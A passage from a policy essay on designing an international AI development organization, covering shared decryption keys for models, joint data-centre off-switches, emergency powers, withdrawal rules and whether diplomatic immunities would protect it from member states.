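Forethought suggests encrypting each model and giving every founding member part of it. At least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. The five English-speaking founders, which already share intelligence, would need only one more country. The other four, all important to the chip industry, could block them by acting together.

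This would make it much less useful to seize one country's part. But in most current systems a model has to be unlocked in the chips' memory while it runs, so a host that controlled the building could try to copy it then without asking the other founders. Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible.

The founders would also have access to off-switches for the data centres, mainly to stop the United States from taking over the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* likewise favours joint off-switches to keep rivals from attacking each other. But one angry government could stop everyone's work if it could use a switch alone, and if several governments had to agree, a host might take control of the site before they agreed.

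### Emergency powers and rules for leaving

An organization needs someone who can act when its members cannot meet. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the Director-General could change the limits on training, chip clusters and research for up to 30 days if waiting would create a security risk. Both the United States and China would have to approve any longer change. The organization would most need such changes in a war between the two countries, but the changes would probably lapse after 30 days.

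Emergency powers that last longer would be more useful but also more dangerous. Avenol used the League's emergency powers to dismiss staff on a scale the Assembly had not intended. A treaty could reduce this risk by limiting the director to protective steps, such as pausing training, moving staff and locking models. It could also require a second officer's signature, since the League's treasurer protected its money by refusing to sign. But two officers from rival countries might disagree and leave the organization unable to act.

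The treaty should also settle whether members at war can still vote and have access to models, and whether they must still pay. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons let either side withdraw on six months' notice if extraordinary events had put its "supreme interests" at risk. Scher and colleagues' draft would require 12 months' notice, giving the other members more time to prepare.

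The requirement to give up chips would be hard to enforce. A state that leaves because it believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to let foreign inspectors remove its most valuable computers. The remaining members would then have to use sanctions or force, and either could start the conflict that the treaty was meant to prevent. A state that leaves an international AI developer also keeps what its scientists have learned, and no exit rule can reverse that.

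### Would the immunities be worthless?

There is a strong case that the immunities would not hold. A rule against searching buildings will not stop a government that expects a rival to gain a decisive military advantage. The United States has also put severe pressure on the International Criminal Court without entering its premises, and it has far more control over AI chips and software than over courts.

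But this argument applies mainly to extreme crises. In ordinary times, immunities would still protect the organization from private lawsuits, taxes and local police. During a tense rivalry, a clear treaty would also give the host a reason to refuse a powerful member's request to search the site. These benefits would be worth having even if the protection failed in a major war.

The more hopeful view is that rivals would respect the immunities because they needed the organization. Being needed helped the BIS survive the Second World War and may have kept Russia in ITER. Forethought argues that the United States depends on its allies for AI chips and talent, which gives them bargaining power. Rivals would also learn more about each other's work inside a joint project than by spying on national ones. This knowledge matters because, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues, a standoff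 based on threats of sabotage is stable only while states can see and disrupt each other's projects.

This dependence may not last. Forethought notes that the United States would need its allies less if it built its own chip industry, or once it owned enough chips to develop AGI. A member that obtained a copy of the finished model would also need its partners much less. The members would therefore depend on each other less once the model was built and worth stealing than while the organization was still building it.

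A controller might last longer than a developer because its members could not keep the benefit it provides if they broke it up. It would regularly assure each rival that the other was not secretly training a dangerous model. Both rivals would have to keep letting inspectors in, though, which Iran has refused to do at its bombed sites.
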